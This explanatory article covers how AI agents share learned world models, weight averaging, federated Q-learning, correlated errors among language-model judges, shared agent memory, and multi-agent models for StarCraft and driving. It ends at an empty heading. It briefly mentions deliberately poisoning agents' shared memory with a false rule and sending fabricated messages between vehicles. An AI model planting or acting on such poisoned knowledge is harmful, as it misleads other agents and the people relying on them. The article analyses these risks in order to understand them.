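# Shared world models among AI agents: how learned knowledge is pooled and how errors spread

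## What is a world model, and what does it mean to share one?

In artificial intelligence, a world model is an agent's learned knowledge of what a given action leads to in a given situation. For example, a robot has a world model if it can predict that a push will topple a stack of boxes, and a customer-service program has one if it can predict how a cancellation will affect an order. A shared world model is all or part of a world model that several agents read from, write to or train together. Sharing means each agent doesn't have to learn everything itself, but it also lets one agent's mistake spread to agents that would never have made it.

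### States, actions and transitions

An agent is a program that observes an environment and chooses actions in it. The environment could be a kitchen, a racetrack in a video game, or a shop's order system. Its state at any moment is all the facts that affect what happens next. After the agent acts, the state changes, and the agent makes a new observation and chooses its next action.

Researchers describe the change with a transition function, written p(next state | state, action). The bar means "given", so the function gives the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and the agent's action. When a robot's gripper closes on a wet glass, the function might assign 0.9 to "glass held" and 0.1 to "glass on the floor". The probabilities of all possible outcomes add up to one. The agent never sees the environment's true transition function directly. The agent's world model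 approximates that function from experience, and the difference between the two is the model error. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) judges this error by its effect on planning rather than by statistical fit. That seems right, because a model may predict the colour of the glass badly without making the agent's plans worse.

The term "world model" has no settled meaning. In *Agentic World Modeling*, a preprint that surveys more than 400 works, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that a vision researcher may judge a world model by how good its generated frames look, while a specialist in reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) asks whether it improves performance on a task. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, defines it as a compressed model of the physical world's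 state transitions, built with finite computing power. Read strictly, this definition excludes knowledge such as a shop's refund policy. Chu and colleagues include it, because they count the rules of software and of social institutions among the laws a world model may have to capture. Their broader definition is more useful for discussing sharing, because much of what language-model agents pass to one another is knowledge of this kind.

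A world model does not include an agent's goals. The agent's policy, its way of choosing actions, uses the model to predict what each action would lead to and then chooses according to those goals. Two agents with opposed goals could therefore use the same world model. Agents can also share policies, and *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2026) lists policies, value functions (estimates of how much reward to expect from a situation) and learned models as the things that distributed learners exchange. A copied policy produces behaviour suited to another agent's goal, but an agent can use the predictions from a copied world model for its own.

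### General rules and current beliefs

"Heating an egg cooks it" is a general rule, while "the egg is in the fridge" is a belief, something an agent takes to be true now. Agents need beliefs because they seldom observe the whole state. For example, they can't see an egg behind a closed fridge door. In the standard notation, which Chu and colleagues follow, the agent computes its next belief from its current belief, the action it has just taken and the observation that follows. This computation relies partly on general rules, so an agent that puts an egg into boiling water and leaves the kitchen can believe ten minutes later that the egg is cooked, without looking.

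*AGI Maze as a Benchmark Framework for World-Modeling Agents* (2026) argues that, besides a game's rules, an agent must represent the game's state, including the parts it cannot see. Discussions of language-model agents often treat world modelling as discovering the rules. *WALL-E 2.0*, a language-model agent that Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) built for simulated households and a Minecraft-like game, stores rules and state separately. One of its action rules is, in effect, that making an item fails if no table is nearby. A scene graph, a network of objects and the spatial relations between them, records where things are.

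Beliefs and rules go wrong in different ways. A false belief was usually true when the agent formed it, but then something changed, such as somebody eating the egg. The agent can correct it by looking in the fridge, and the error only affects plans that involve that egg. A false rule produces a wrong prediction every time its conditions recur, and looking around does not expose it. Somebody has to perform the action, compare the outcome with the prediction and trace the mismatch to the rule. Even then, the rule may hold under conditions that nobody wrote down.

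False rules can also lead to false beliefs about the current state, and vice versa. An agent that relies on a false rule will have false beliefs about everything it has acted on without checking the result. Conversely, an agent that "heats an egg" in a pan it wrongly believes contains one may conclude that heating does not cook eggs. Updating the record can also introduce errors. Zhou and colleagues update the scene graph by taking the union of the old graph and the agent's latest observations. Because a union only adds entries, this formula, taken literally, would keep a moved object on record at both its old and new places unless another step removed the old entry.

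### Network weights, maps and written rules

The idea of an internal model that an agent uses to predict events goes back at least to the psychologist Kenneth Craik in 1943. Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture of 1990 joined learning, planning and acting in one loop around such a model. Much of the current literature's vocabulary comes from *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), where the world model consists of the weights of two neural networks, the millions of numbers that training adjusts.

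In a car-racing game, an agent first drove at random 10,000 times while its images and actions were recorded. One network learned to compress each image into 32 numbers, called the latent state. A second network learned to predict the next latent state from the current one, the action and a running summary of earlier steps. Neither network received any information about the score. A controller with only 867 adjustable numbers then learned to steer using the outputs of both networks. It averaged 906 points over 100 trials, above the 900 needed to solve the game. Without the predictive network, the average was 632.

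In a second experiment, the controller trained only on imagined rollouts, which are sequences of future states that the world model predicts one after another. The task was to dodge fireballs for as long as possible, up to a limit of 2,100 time steps. Ha and Schmidhuber varied how random the model's predictions were. At the least random setting, the monsters in the imagined game never fired, so the controller survived an average of 2,086 steps there but only 193 in the real game, slightly worse than random play. At a much more random setting, it averaged 918 steps in the imagined game and 1,092 in the real one. Training had pushed the controller towards whatever scored well in the model, including behaviour that worked only because of the model's errors. If several agents had trained in the least random version of the model, they could all have failed to dodge fireballs in the real game.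 Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which many systems fail in the same way at once because they share a component.

Robots often store knowledge of their surroundings as a map. In simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM), a robot maps an unknown place while working out its own position in it. Cavolowsky (2025), in *Building Better Multi-Agent Systems*, counts such maps as world models, alongside neural networks and the symbolic rules of classical planning. The distinction between rules and beliefs is less clear for a map, because "there is a wall here" is a belief about the present layout that the robot can also use to predict what will happen if it drives forward.

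Language models introduced the third form, written text. A language model already holds a great deal of general knowledge in its weights, so in a new environment it may need little more than a list of corrections. The first version of *WALL-E* (2024) therefore built its world model from a language model and a few learned rules. In the second version, Zhou and colleagues had the language model predict whether each action would succeed and compared the predictions with what happened. The model then wrote rules from the real outcomes and translated them into short programs. A pruning step kept a small set of rules that corrected as many of the wrong predictions as possible. Zhou and colleagues report a 98 per cent success rate after four rounds on ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation.

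*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) surveys this family of systems and gives "must hold a knife before slicing" as an example of a rule that one agent derived from its own failures. Agents also store memories, which are records of single episodes, such as "order shipped, customer cancelled, refund issued". An accurate memory can still mislead, because the agent that reads it has to decide how far it generalises.

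The form of a world model affects how easily an error in it can be found and fixed. A person or a program can read a written rule, test it and delete it. They can also check a map against the real place and correct a misplaced wall. Errors in weights are harder to fix because knowledge such as "monsters shoot fireballs" isn't stored in any single number, so correcting it usually requires more training. Li and colleagues describe trained weights as giving faithful predictions that are hard to verify, whereas program code gives predictions that anyone can check but works only where the environment's rules can be written as code. Free text is easy to edit, but it is also easy to introduce errors when writing it.

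### Who sends what, and who can change it

Agents can share a world model in four main ways, which differ in what the agents exchange and in who can change the result.

| Arrangement | What travels | Who can change the shared knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| One model trained on everyone's data | Each agent's raw experience goes in; predictions or a copy of the model come back | Whoever runs the training; an agent has influence only through the data it supplies |
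| Separate models merged at intervals | Changes to weights, or abstracted rules | Whoever applies the merging procedure; each agent contributes and may keep parts of its own model |
| Messages between peers | Beliefs, rules or latent states | Each agent changes its own model only; no common copy exists |
| A common store | Text or structured records | Every agent with permission to write |

The first arrangement can use all the evidence, but Cavolowsky notes that the number of action combinations a central model must cover grows exponentially with the size of the team. Ten agents with five possible actions each have 9,765,625 combinations. The central model is also a single point of failure. A less obvious effect is that data from one environment can change what the system learns about another, even with no direct link between the two. In *Learning Shared Dynamics with Meta-World Models*,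 Wu, Li and Wang (2018) trained one predictive network on variants of the video game Pong that looked different but obeyed the same physics. Each variant had its own image-compressing network. Prediction errors from all the variants adjusted the common network, which in turn shaped how each separate network represented its own game.

In federated learning, agents usually merge what they have learned at intervals. They share only model updates or abstracted rules and keep their raw data to themselves, often for privacy. Whoever merges the contributions therefore cannot check the original data to see whether a surprising update reflects an unusual environment or a mistake.

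How knowledge spreads through peer messages depends largely on the topology, the pattern of who receives whose messages. If each of ten agents writes to all the others, there are 90 one-way links. In a chain of ten there are nine, and a claim passed from one end to the other goes through eight intermediaries, each of which may alter or drop it. Messages can also be numerical. Wang and Zhang (2025), in *GenAI-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning towards Distributed Agent Intelligence*, propose but do not demonstrate that agents could exchange latent states as a compact substitute for explicit descriptions. This would require the numbers to mean the same thing to the sender and the receiver. Wu and colleagues found that they could not assume this, so they added a penalty during training to pull the separate representations together.

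A common store, or shared store, is a memory of text or structured records that several agents read and write. It needs no training step, so a new entry can influence other agents the next time they consult it. If someone writes a correction, it can spread just as quickly.

Real systems mix these arrangements. In one common design, agents train together around a central model and then act separately. Cavolowsky concedes that this makes it hard to distinguish central from distributed arrangements.

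### Ten agents and a cancelled order

An example adapted from *FedWorld* (Hou, 2026), a scheme for exchanging rules among agents, shows what can happen when an agent shares what it has learned. Ten customer-service agents each work for a different shop and learn from its customers what happens when someone cancels an order after shipment. Customers get a refund at eight of the shops and store credit at the other two, which agents 9 and 10 serve.

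Suppose agent 3 in a refund shop has never handled a cancellation after shipment. Agent 1 has handled dozens and passes on the rule "cancelling after shipment leads to a refund". Agent 3 adopts the rule, meaning that it asserts the rule or relies on it as a premise rather than only storing it. Agent 3 then gives its first such customer the right answer, which is the kind of benefit sharing is meant to provide.

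The same rule then reaches agent 9, which already knows from experience that its shop gives credit. If the rule replaces this correct knowledge, the result is negative transfer, which means that shared knowledge has made an agent worse at something. This can happen even when every agent was right about its own shop, because the rule was shared without its scope, the set of agents or conditions for which it holds.

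A transition function learned from pooled records can be wrong for every shop that supplied them. Suppose eight shops always refund cancellations, two always give credit, and all ten handle the same number. A model trained on all the records, with no note of which shop each came from, will learn a probability of 0.8 for a refund and 0.2 for credit. Those probabilities are correct for the pool but wrong for each shop. If the state includes the shop's policy, the records no longer contradict each other.

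Now a plain error. Agent 4 cancels an order on the day a customer's loyalty points happen to expire, and infers that cancelling after shipment wipes out the points. This is false in all ten shops, so no statement of scope can rescue it; the group has to discard it. (Had an outsider slipped the same sentence into the agents' memory on purpose, that would be poisoning, and the words would look no different.)

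A majority vote might correct agent 4, but it would also overrule agents 9 and 10, who are right, and it would not reliably stop the loyalty-points rule. If only two of the other nine agents have served a customer with points, the remaining seven have no evidence against the rule, and their silence is easily mistaken for agreement. If those seven adopt the rule and keep it, eight of the ten agents would be in a false consensus, sharing a false belief that only one of them had any reason to form.

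## What do agents gain by pooling what they learn?

Pooling can give an agent coverage, which is knowledge of situations it has never met, and precision, which is a better estimate of something it has met only a few times. In the shop example, agent 3 gained coverage when agent 1 told it about refunds. Agents can gain precision by pooling records of the same kind of event. Suppose all ten shops use the same courier, and each agent wants to know how often parcels arrive late. If the true rate is 30 per cent, an agent that has tracked 20 parcels will typically be off by about 10 percentage points. If all ten agents pool their records of 20 parcels each, the typical error falls to about 3 points.

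Pooling lets agents cover more situations when their experiences differ, but it makes their estimates more precise only when several of them have measured the same thing. The knowledge that adds coverage is therefore often poorly checked. If each of ten agents has met a random fifth of all possible situations, together they have met about 89 per cent of them. But in roughly three out of ten of those situations, only one agent has any experience. If that agent misread what happened, the others have no evidence that would reveal the mistake.

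### Hinton's argument about identical networks

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who helped develop modern neural networks, says that copies of the same network can share knowledge by looking at different parts of the data and then averaging their weights. In the abstract for the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, he claims that this makes them "millions of times more efficient than us at sharing information", and gives it as one reason large chatbots know so much more than any one person.

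Suppose two copies of a neural network start with identical weights, one of which is 0.50. Copy A computes from its data that this weight should rise by 0.04, and copy B computes from its own data that it should rise by 0.02. Both copies raise the weight by the average, 0.03, to 0.53. If the two batches of data are the same size, a single network trained on both would have taken the same step. Each copy has therefore learned from the other's data without seeing it. Hinton's *Can the brain do weight-sharing?* ranks this as the most significant kind of weight-sharing because it lets many machines process a very large dataset in parallel.

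*Hinton*, a set of third-party notes on one of his lectures, estimates that a sentence carries about 100 bits and an exchange of weight changes carries trillions. The scale is plausible. A network with a billion weights, at 16 bits each, sends 16 billion bits per exchange, as much as 160 million sentences. However, these figures measure how much an exchange can carry, not how much the sender has learned. If copy B has seen only one cancelled order, copy A learns no more about cancellations from B's billion weight changes than it would from a short note.

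The argument also assumes that each weight has the same function in every copy. This requires the same architecture and, in practice, usually a common starting point. Two networks that began with different random weights can store the same knowledge in different places, so averaging their weights may destroy it. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton (2023) contrasts digital models, which computers can replicate exactly, with analog systems like brains, whose knowledge is tied to particular hardware. The data must also be compatible, since averaging can harm a copy whose environment differs from the others'.

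Networks with different weights can still learn from each other's predictions. *Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation* describes training two networks on separate parts of a dataset while also training each to match the other's predictions. It reports that this makes training on very large datasets about twice as fast. This figure measures training time, so it doesn't contradict Hinton's "millions", but it is a better guide to what a working system might gain.

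Most teams of language-model agents keep their weights fixed while they work and exchange text rather than weight changes, which is much closer to the narrow channel that Hinton attributes to people. His argument explains how one model can absorb so much during training, but gives little reason to expect the same efficiency from agents that exchange notes.

### When N agents need 1/N of the samples each

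Most of the mathematical theory of the precision gain is about federated Q-learning. In Q-learning, an agent keeps a table with one entry for every combination of state and action. Each entry estimates the total future reward from taking that action in that state, with rewards discounted by a factor γ (gamma), a number below one, for each step into the future. The table combines what an action leads to with how rewarding that is, so it isn't strictly a world model, but an agent learns both from the same kind of experience.

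Woo, Joshi and Chi (2023), in *The Blessing of Heterogeneity in Federated Q-Learning*, analyse a group of N agents, each with its own table. In every round, each agent draws a random outcome for every entry and moves the entry slightly towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action. At intervals, a server averages the tables and sends the result back to everyone. Woo and colleagues prove that every entry will, with high probability, be within ε (epsilon) of its true value once each agent has collected a number of samples of the order of

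|S| × |A| / (N × (1 − γ)⁵ × ε²)

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and the formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. Because N is in the denominator, ten agents need about a tenth of the samples each. If one agent would need a million, each of the ten needs about 100,000. The group as a whole still collects a million, so pooling saves each agent time without reducing the total experience required.

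The proof assumes that all the agents act in the same environment with the same rewards, that their samples are independent of one another, and that they average their tables often enough to keep them from drifting far apart. It covers only tables with a finite number of entries, not neural networks. Even under these conditions, the guarantee is looser than the best one known for a single agent by a factor of 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, the pooled guarantee becomes the better one only at around 100 agents, although real groups might benefit sooner.

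Woo and colleagues also study agents that cannot sample every outcome on demand and learn only from what they encounter on their own paths. They find that no single agent has to visit everything, as long as the group does. Simple averaging uses this experience badly because it gives the uninformed guess of an agent that has never tried an action the same weight as an experienced agent's estimate. This can multiply the number of samples the guarantee requires by as much as N. Giving more weight to agents that have tried the action more often removes this increase but requires sending twice as much data.

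The weighted version also shows that pooling can extend coverage without improving precision. The number of samples each agent needs is inversely proportional to N times the group's average visit rate for the least-visited entry. Suppose only one of ten agents ever visits that entry, in 1 per cent of its steps. The average rate is 0.1 per cent, and ten times this is 1 per cent, the visitor's own rate. The other nine agents get an estimate they could never have made themselves, but it is no more precise than the one the visitor could have made alone.

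*Federated Control in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) goes further and confines each agent to its own region of the environment. If the regions are about equal in size, the amount of experience each agent needs again falls in proportion to the number of agents, here because each has less to explore. Communication can also be a burden, and in the analysis by Woo and colleagues the number of averaging rounds may grow with the number of agents. *Sample Complexity of Average-Reward Q-Learning* (2026) proves a linear speed-up for agents that maximise their average reward per step, and the number of rounds they need doesn't depend on the size of the group.

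The speed-up can also vanish. *On the Convergence Rates of Federated Q-Learning across Heterogeneous Environments* (2024) studies agents whose environments differ. If these agents take too many steps on their own between averagings, the bound on samples no longer depends on the number of agents, N, so adding agents is not guaranteed to reduce the samples needed.

### How correlated errors limit precision

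The 1/N result depends on independent samples. Suppose instead that N agents estimate the same quantity, such as the courier's rate of late deliveries, and any two agents' errors have correlation r. Each agent's error has variance σ², a measure of how widely the errors scatter. When r is 0, knowing one agent's error doesn't help predict another's, and when r is 1, the errors always rise and fall together.

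The variance of the sum of the estimates has N terms of σ², one per agent, and N(N − 1) terms of rσ², one for each ordered pair of agents. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

σ² × (r + (1 − r)/N)

As N grows, the second term shrinks towards zero but the first stays the same. It is as if each error had a part specific to one agent and a part common to all of them, and averaging cancelled only the specific part. The common part might come from the courier's tracking system, if it sometimes records deliveries a day late for all ten shops.

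N independent estimates would have an average with variance σ²/N. Setting the two expressions equal shows how many independent agents the correlated group is worth:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × r)

With r = 0.2, ten agents are worth 10/2.8, or about 3.6, independent agents. The effective number never exceeds 1/r, which is 5 here, no matter how many agents join.

| Agents | r = 0 | r = 0.05 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.4 |
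|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| Upper limit | none | 20 | 5 | 2.5 |

If the correlation between agents' errors is r = 0.2, going from ten agents to a hundred adds little more than one independent agent's worth of information. Keeping ten agents and reducing the correlation to 0.05 would add more than three independent agents' worth. An agent that repeats another has the same error, so it adds nothing to precision, even if the repetition looks like support. The formula doesn't limit coverage, though. Ten agents that have explored ten different buildings know about ten buildings even if they all make the same kinds of mistake.

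### Nine judges worth about two

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured r for nine language models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled every pair, and Kohli took their majority answer as correct. He then calculated the correlation between errors for all 36 pairs of models.

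The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Their majority vote was right on 72.0 per cent of items, while the best single model was right on 71.8 per cent. In a simulation where models with the same individual error rates voted independently, the majority was right about 94 per cent of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. On two further sets of sentence pairs, the best model was more accurate than the panel of nine, by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

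Ambiguous questions, where the majority's answer is not obviously right, could explain some of the correlation. But Kohli allowed for difficulty in the simulation, and even on items where at least 80 per cent of people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.67 independent ones. Choosing models from different developers barely helped. The most correlated pair, at 0.60, was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46. Weighting votes by accuracy, or by error rates inferred from the votes themselves, closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the real panel and the simulated one.

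A panel can be useful even when its effective number of judges is low. *SynthAVE* (2026), a system for labelling e-commerce data, used 21 combinations of models and prompts as judges. Their average correlation was 0.36, which made them equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges, yet the panel was more accurate than any single judge in it. Variety among model families did matter here, since the correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them.

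These measurements come from votes on questions where every model saw the same text. Agents that pool experience have often observed different events, so their errors may be less correlated. But if the same language model interprets all the events, it can misread them in the same way.

### Sharing work on a single task

Fioresi, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Share*, tested pooling among teams of agents that searched the web, read files and ran code. Three teams worked on the same task at the same time, and a language model then chose the final answer from their answers. After each step, a small trained model decided whether to save the result in a memory open to all three teams. The other teams saw a one-sentence summary of each saved result and could fetch the full version.

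Fioresi and colleagues tested their system on two benchmarks of multi-step tasks, AssistantBench (181 web tasks) and GAIA (165 tasks). They compared it with a single team and with three teams that shared nothing until the end. The table shows accuracy and average time per task.

| Model and benchmark | One team | Three separate teams | Three teams sharing memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, AssistantBench | 13.4%, 1,084 s | 14.7%, 2,239 s | 20.3%, 1,479 s |
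| Qwen3-32B, GAIA | 22.5%, 758 s | 24.8%, 1,569 s | 30.4%, 892 s |
| GPT-5.1, AssistantBench | 21.7%, 724 s | 24.0%, 1,389 s | 26.7%, 882 s |
| GPT-5.1, GAIA | 37.5%, 815 s | 47.9%, 1,005 s | 49.1%, 781 s |

Compared with separate teams, teams that shared were more accurate in all four cases and took 22 to 43 per cent less time. On GAIA, the accuracy gain was about two tasks out of 165 for GPT-5.1, which could easily be chance, and about nine for Qwen3-32B. A single team, with only a third as many agents, was faster than the sharing teams in three of the four cases.

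Sharing every step made GPT-5.1 teams less accurate, though they were still faster than separate teams. Accuracy fell from 24.0 to 23.0 per cent on AssistantBench and from 47.9 to 44.2 per cent on GAIA. The trained filter kept about 85 per cent of steps on AssistantBench, so a fairly small amount of clutter may have lowered accuracy. Adding teams also helped only up to a point. On GAIA, five sharing teams scored 31.6 per cent, while ten scored 29.1 per cent and took twice as long.

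### Remembering across tasks

The memory in that experiment lasted only one task. In *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied agents that carry lessons from one task to the next. Their system, LLMA-Mem, records what happened in each task and periodically turns similar successes into a general procedure. They ran it with four language models on 100 tasks each in coding, research and database work. Another language model graded the results, and the final score combined the quality of the work and of the agents' communication.

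LLMA-Mem scored higher than agents without memory in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and domain, by between 0.3 and 5.9 points on a 100-point scale. But each agent had a private memory in these main tests, so the gains are mostly evidence for the value of memory rather than pooling. Wu and colleagues compared private and shared memory directly in one setting, coding with Qwen3-32B. Agents with private memories scored 49.4, those with a fully shared memory 48.6, and those with no memory 48.0. A hybrid with private records but shared procedures scored 46.9, worse than no memory. They attribute this to the agents' different roles, since a debugging agent might retrieve advice that suited a planning agent. The differences are small and come from one model in one domain, but MARBLE, an older system with shared memory, also scored below no memory in 7 of the 12 combinations.

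Larger teams cost much more. On 16 research tasks, teams of seven agents scored 4 to 19 points higher overall than a single agent, depending on the model, but used five to nearly seven times as many tokens, the units of text for which model providers usually charge. For three of the four models, the quality of the work itself changed by little more than a point. The rest of the improvement is hard to interpret, because half the score is for communication, and a lone agent has nobody to communicate with. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, five agents did slightly better overall than seven.

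A fairer test of team size gives every team the same budget. Wu and colleagues cite a controlled study by Kim and colleagues (2025) that did this and found that adding agents could lower performance, especially on long tasks. The extra agents used part of the budget for coordination, competed for the same tools and amplified one another's errors.

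## How do robots and simulated agents share a learned model of their surroundings?

Robots and simulated agents often share a neural network that predicts what will happen next, or a map of their surroundings. A group usually trains the network on every agent's experience and builds the map by joining maps that each robot made alone. Agents can also keep their own models and exchange latent states, the compressed descriptions those models work with.

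### One network, many points of view

A common test for teams of learning agents is the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of small battles from a strategy game. A separate agent controls each fighting unit, sees only the part of the battlefield around it, and must cooperate with its teammates against the game's built-in opponent. *Transformer World Model for Sample Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Deihim, Alonso and Apostolopoulou, 2025) presents MATWM, a world model for such teams. All the agents use the same network, which is trained on an equal share of experience from each agent.

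First, the agents act in the real game and store what they observed, what they did and what reward followed. The network then learns to predict these records. After that, each agent practises in imagined rollouts that begin from real moments in its own records. A rollout works as follows:

1. An encoder compresses the agent's observation into a latent state of 32 variables, each with 32 possible values.
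2. A teammate predictor estimates, from the agent's latent states so far, how likely each teammate is to take each possible action.
3. The agent's policy chooses an action, using the latent state, a running summary of earlier steps and the teammate predictions.
4. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, combines the action with the latent state and updates the running summary. From this summary, smaller networks predict the next latent state, the reward and whether the game has ended.
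5. The predicted latent state takes the place of a new observation, and the process repeats from step 2, for up to 16 steps.

Training then adjusts the policy towards actions that led to high predicted rewards. In teams of up to three agents, each update uses 512 imagined rollouts of 16 steps, or 8,192 steps in total. These teams make an update after every step in the real game, so the agents can learn a lot from little real experience.

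Each rollout follows one agent and includes the others only through the teammate predictions and their expected effects on what that agent sees. Two agents that start from the same moment can therefore imagine contradictory futures, such as one where an enemy dies and one where it survives. Deihim and colleagues accept this because a joint rollout would need more memory as the team grew, and could train agents to depend on information they would not have in the real game. The agents share general rules about how events unfold, but each has its own beliefs about the current battle.

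A shared network also has to distinguish between agents, because the same move can have different effects depending on which agent makes it. MATWM gives each agent's actions their own numbers, so if the first agent's actions are 0, 1 and 2, the second agent's are 3, 4 and 5. Removing the separate numbering lowered the score in a cooperative version of Pong from 54.5 to 38.4, but made almost no difference in a battle with three units on each side.

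Teammates also change as they learn, so old records show how they used to behave. MATWM therefore trains its network mostly on recent experience, and a record about 3,500 steps old is half as likely to be chosen as a new one. When Deihim and colleagues gave every record an equal chance of being chosen, the win rate in a battle with eight units on each side fell from 65 to 52 per cent. Even with the preference for recent records, performance sometimes dropped for a while during training. Deihim and colleagues suspect that the network had fallen behind the agents' changing policies.

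### How much real experience a world model saves

Deihim and colleagues tested MATWM on 12 SMAC maps, allowing 50,000 steps in the real game on the nine easier maps and 200,000 on the three harder ones. It won 61.1 per cent of games on average, compared with 57.1 per cent for MARIE, an earlier world model for teams, and 24.3 per cent for QPLEX, the best method without a world model. Because there were only four training runs per map and their results varied widely, the lead over MARIE is weak evidence, but the lead over QPLEX is much more convincing.

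In Pistonball, where 20 agents move a ball by raising and lowering pistons, MATWM scored 92.6 after 50,000 steps, while the best method without a world model scored 8.4. Deihim and colleagues cite earlier studies suggesting that such methods would need nearly a million steps to match MATWM's score.

These results show the value of a world model, but not of sharing one, because none of the comparisons gave each agent a separate network. They also show that in some tasks an agent's model has to account for its teammates. Without the teammate predictor, the win rate in the eight-a-side battle fell from 65 per cent to zero. In the three-a-side battle it fell only from 83 to 65 per cent, and in cooperative Pong the score rose slightly, from 54.5 to 56.3. Deihim and colleagues suggest that a Pong player mainly needs to follow the ball, so predictions about its partner may distract it.

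Agents can also inherit a model one after another. In *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models*, Loo, Trivedi and Meghjani (2025) train a series of partners for a cooking game and keep training the same world model throughout, so later partners benefit from what the model learned with earlier ones.

### Imagining a battle together

Whether an enemy survives the next moment often depends on how many agents attack it at once. To account for this, MATWM has each agent predict what its teammates will do. *MA-JEPA* (Kaplowitz, Obahor and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) instead gives the model every agent's action during training, but is designed so that the agents can manage without it afterwards.

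Like MATWM, MA-JEPA uses the same network weights for all agents, but each agent keeps its own history. During an imagined rollout, every agent chooses an action from its own latent state. A joint predictor takes all the latent states and actions and predicts, for each agent, a compressed code of what that agent will observe next. Each agent combines this code with its own history to form its next latent state, as it would with the code of a real observation. The agents therefore observe the same imagined battle, each from its own position. In the real game, the agents use real observations instead of the joint predictor, and the policies still receive the kind of input they trained on.

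Unlike many world models, MA-JEPA only has to predict the code of the next observation. Those other models learn partly by reconstructing the original observation from the latent state, which can use up capacity on details that don't matter for the task.

Kaplowitz and colleagues tested it on eight SMAC maps with 100,000 to 400,000 real steps. It had or tied for the highest average win rate on four of them. Its average across all eight maps was 84 per cent, slightly below the 86 per cent of DMAWM, another world model from 2026. MAPPO, the best of the methods without a world model, averaged 34 per cent and won no games on the three hardest maps.

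MA-JEPA is harder to compare with MATWM, because Kaplowitz and colleagues did not run MATWM themselves and the two teams used different versions of StarCraft. On a map where two large units face 64 small ones, MA-JEPA won 78 per cent of battles after 200,000 steps, while Deihim and colleagues report 7 per cent for MATWM after the same number.

MA-JEPA trailed DMAWM by the widest margin on a map that requires "kiting", or repeatedly approaching an enemy, hitting it and retreating. It won 74 per cent of these battles, while DMAWM won 96 per cent. Kaplowitz and colleagues suspect that the manoeuvre takes longer than MA-JEPA's imagined rollouts, which last five steps.

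### Vehicles that send each other latent states

When a lorry blocks a car's view, the car needs information from a vehicle that can see past it, even if both vehicles use the same trained network. *Ego-centric Learning of Communicative World Models for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Gao and Zhang, 2025) presents CALL, a system that lets vehicles in the driving simulator CARLA exchange such information. CALL implements, in simulation, the latent-state exchange that Wang and Zhang propose.

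Each vehicle represents its surroundings as an image seen from above, and its world model compresses this image into a latent state. The vehicle sends the latent state to others nearby, together with its waypoints, the points it plans to drive through. A receiving vehicle decodes the message and adds the information to its own image, so it can plan around a car in its blind spot.

To limit messages, each vehicle keeps checking its recent predictions against what happened. If the error is above a threshold, the vehicle extends its communication range by five metres. The table shows how accurately vehicles predicted future latent states with and without messages.

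| Steps ahead | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75% | 87% |
| 30 | 63% | 80% |
| 60 | 58% | 72% |

With messages, predictions 30 steps ahead were more accurate than predictions five steps ahead without them.

In driving tests, a vehicle that received latent states and other cars' waypoints reached 87 per cent of its own waypoints, compared with 52 per cent when it received only latent states. Knowing where other cars planned to go therefore mattered a great deal, and a list of waypoints is far easier to inspect than a latent state. A vehicle with full information about the traffic reached only 80 per cent, and Wang and colleagues suggest that irrelevant details slowed its learning. All these tests took place in one simulated town, and the success rates have no reported margin of error.

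Messages averaged 0.106 megabytes per time step, compared with more than 5.4 megabytes when all 230 vehicles shared their information. Wang and colleagues also describe the larger figure as the amount sent when vehicles share raw sensor data, so it is unclear how much of the fifty-fold reduction comes from compression and how much from contacting fewer vehicles.

A receiver can decode a latent state directly only if it has the same encoder and decoder as the sender. For mixed fleets, Wang and colleagues suggest sending the overhead images themselves, which any vehicle could interpret. This would also avoid a weakness of using the same encoder in every vehicle. If that encoder tends to leave out cyclists, a cyclist can disappear from every message, even if many vehicles have a clear view of the cyclist.

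CALL's messages are most useful when the receiver can't see what they describe, so it can't check them either. A vehicle that misjudges the position of a hidden car passes the error to others, and a fabricated message would exploit the same weakness.

### Video of one world for two agents

Some world models predict video frames instead of compact latent states. If two agents use such a model separately, each can get a plausible video that contradicts the other's. One may show a building on a corner where the other shows an empty lot. *ShareVerse* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapted an existing video generator to produce matching videos for two cars.

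For each car, the system receives a starting image that combines front, rear, left and right views, along with the path the car's cameras will follow. While it generates the two videos, extra layers in the network exchange information between them so that places visible to both cars look the same. Zhu and colleagues trained the system on 55,000 pairs of videos from CARLA. In one example, removing buildings from the simulated map changed the scene consistently for both cars.

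The results are limited. Each video has 49 frames, and all the training data show simulated traffic. On a standard measure of image similarity, the generated frames scored 20.76 decibels against the true ones, or a typical pixel error of about 9 per cent of the full brightness range. Zhu and colleagues leave more complex physical interaction between agents, real-time generation and long-term consistency to future work. Because the user provides the camera paths, the results don't show whether agents could use the system to plan.

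The two videos can match and still be inaccurate. If the generator leaves a parked lorry out of the scene, the views from both cars can show the same empty road.

### How small errors build up over a rollout

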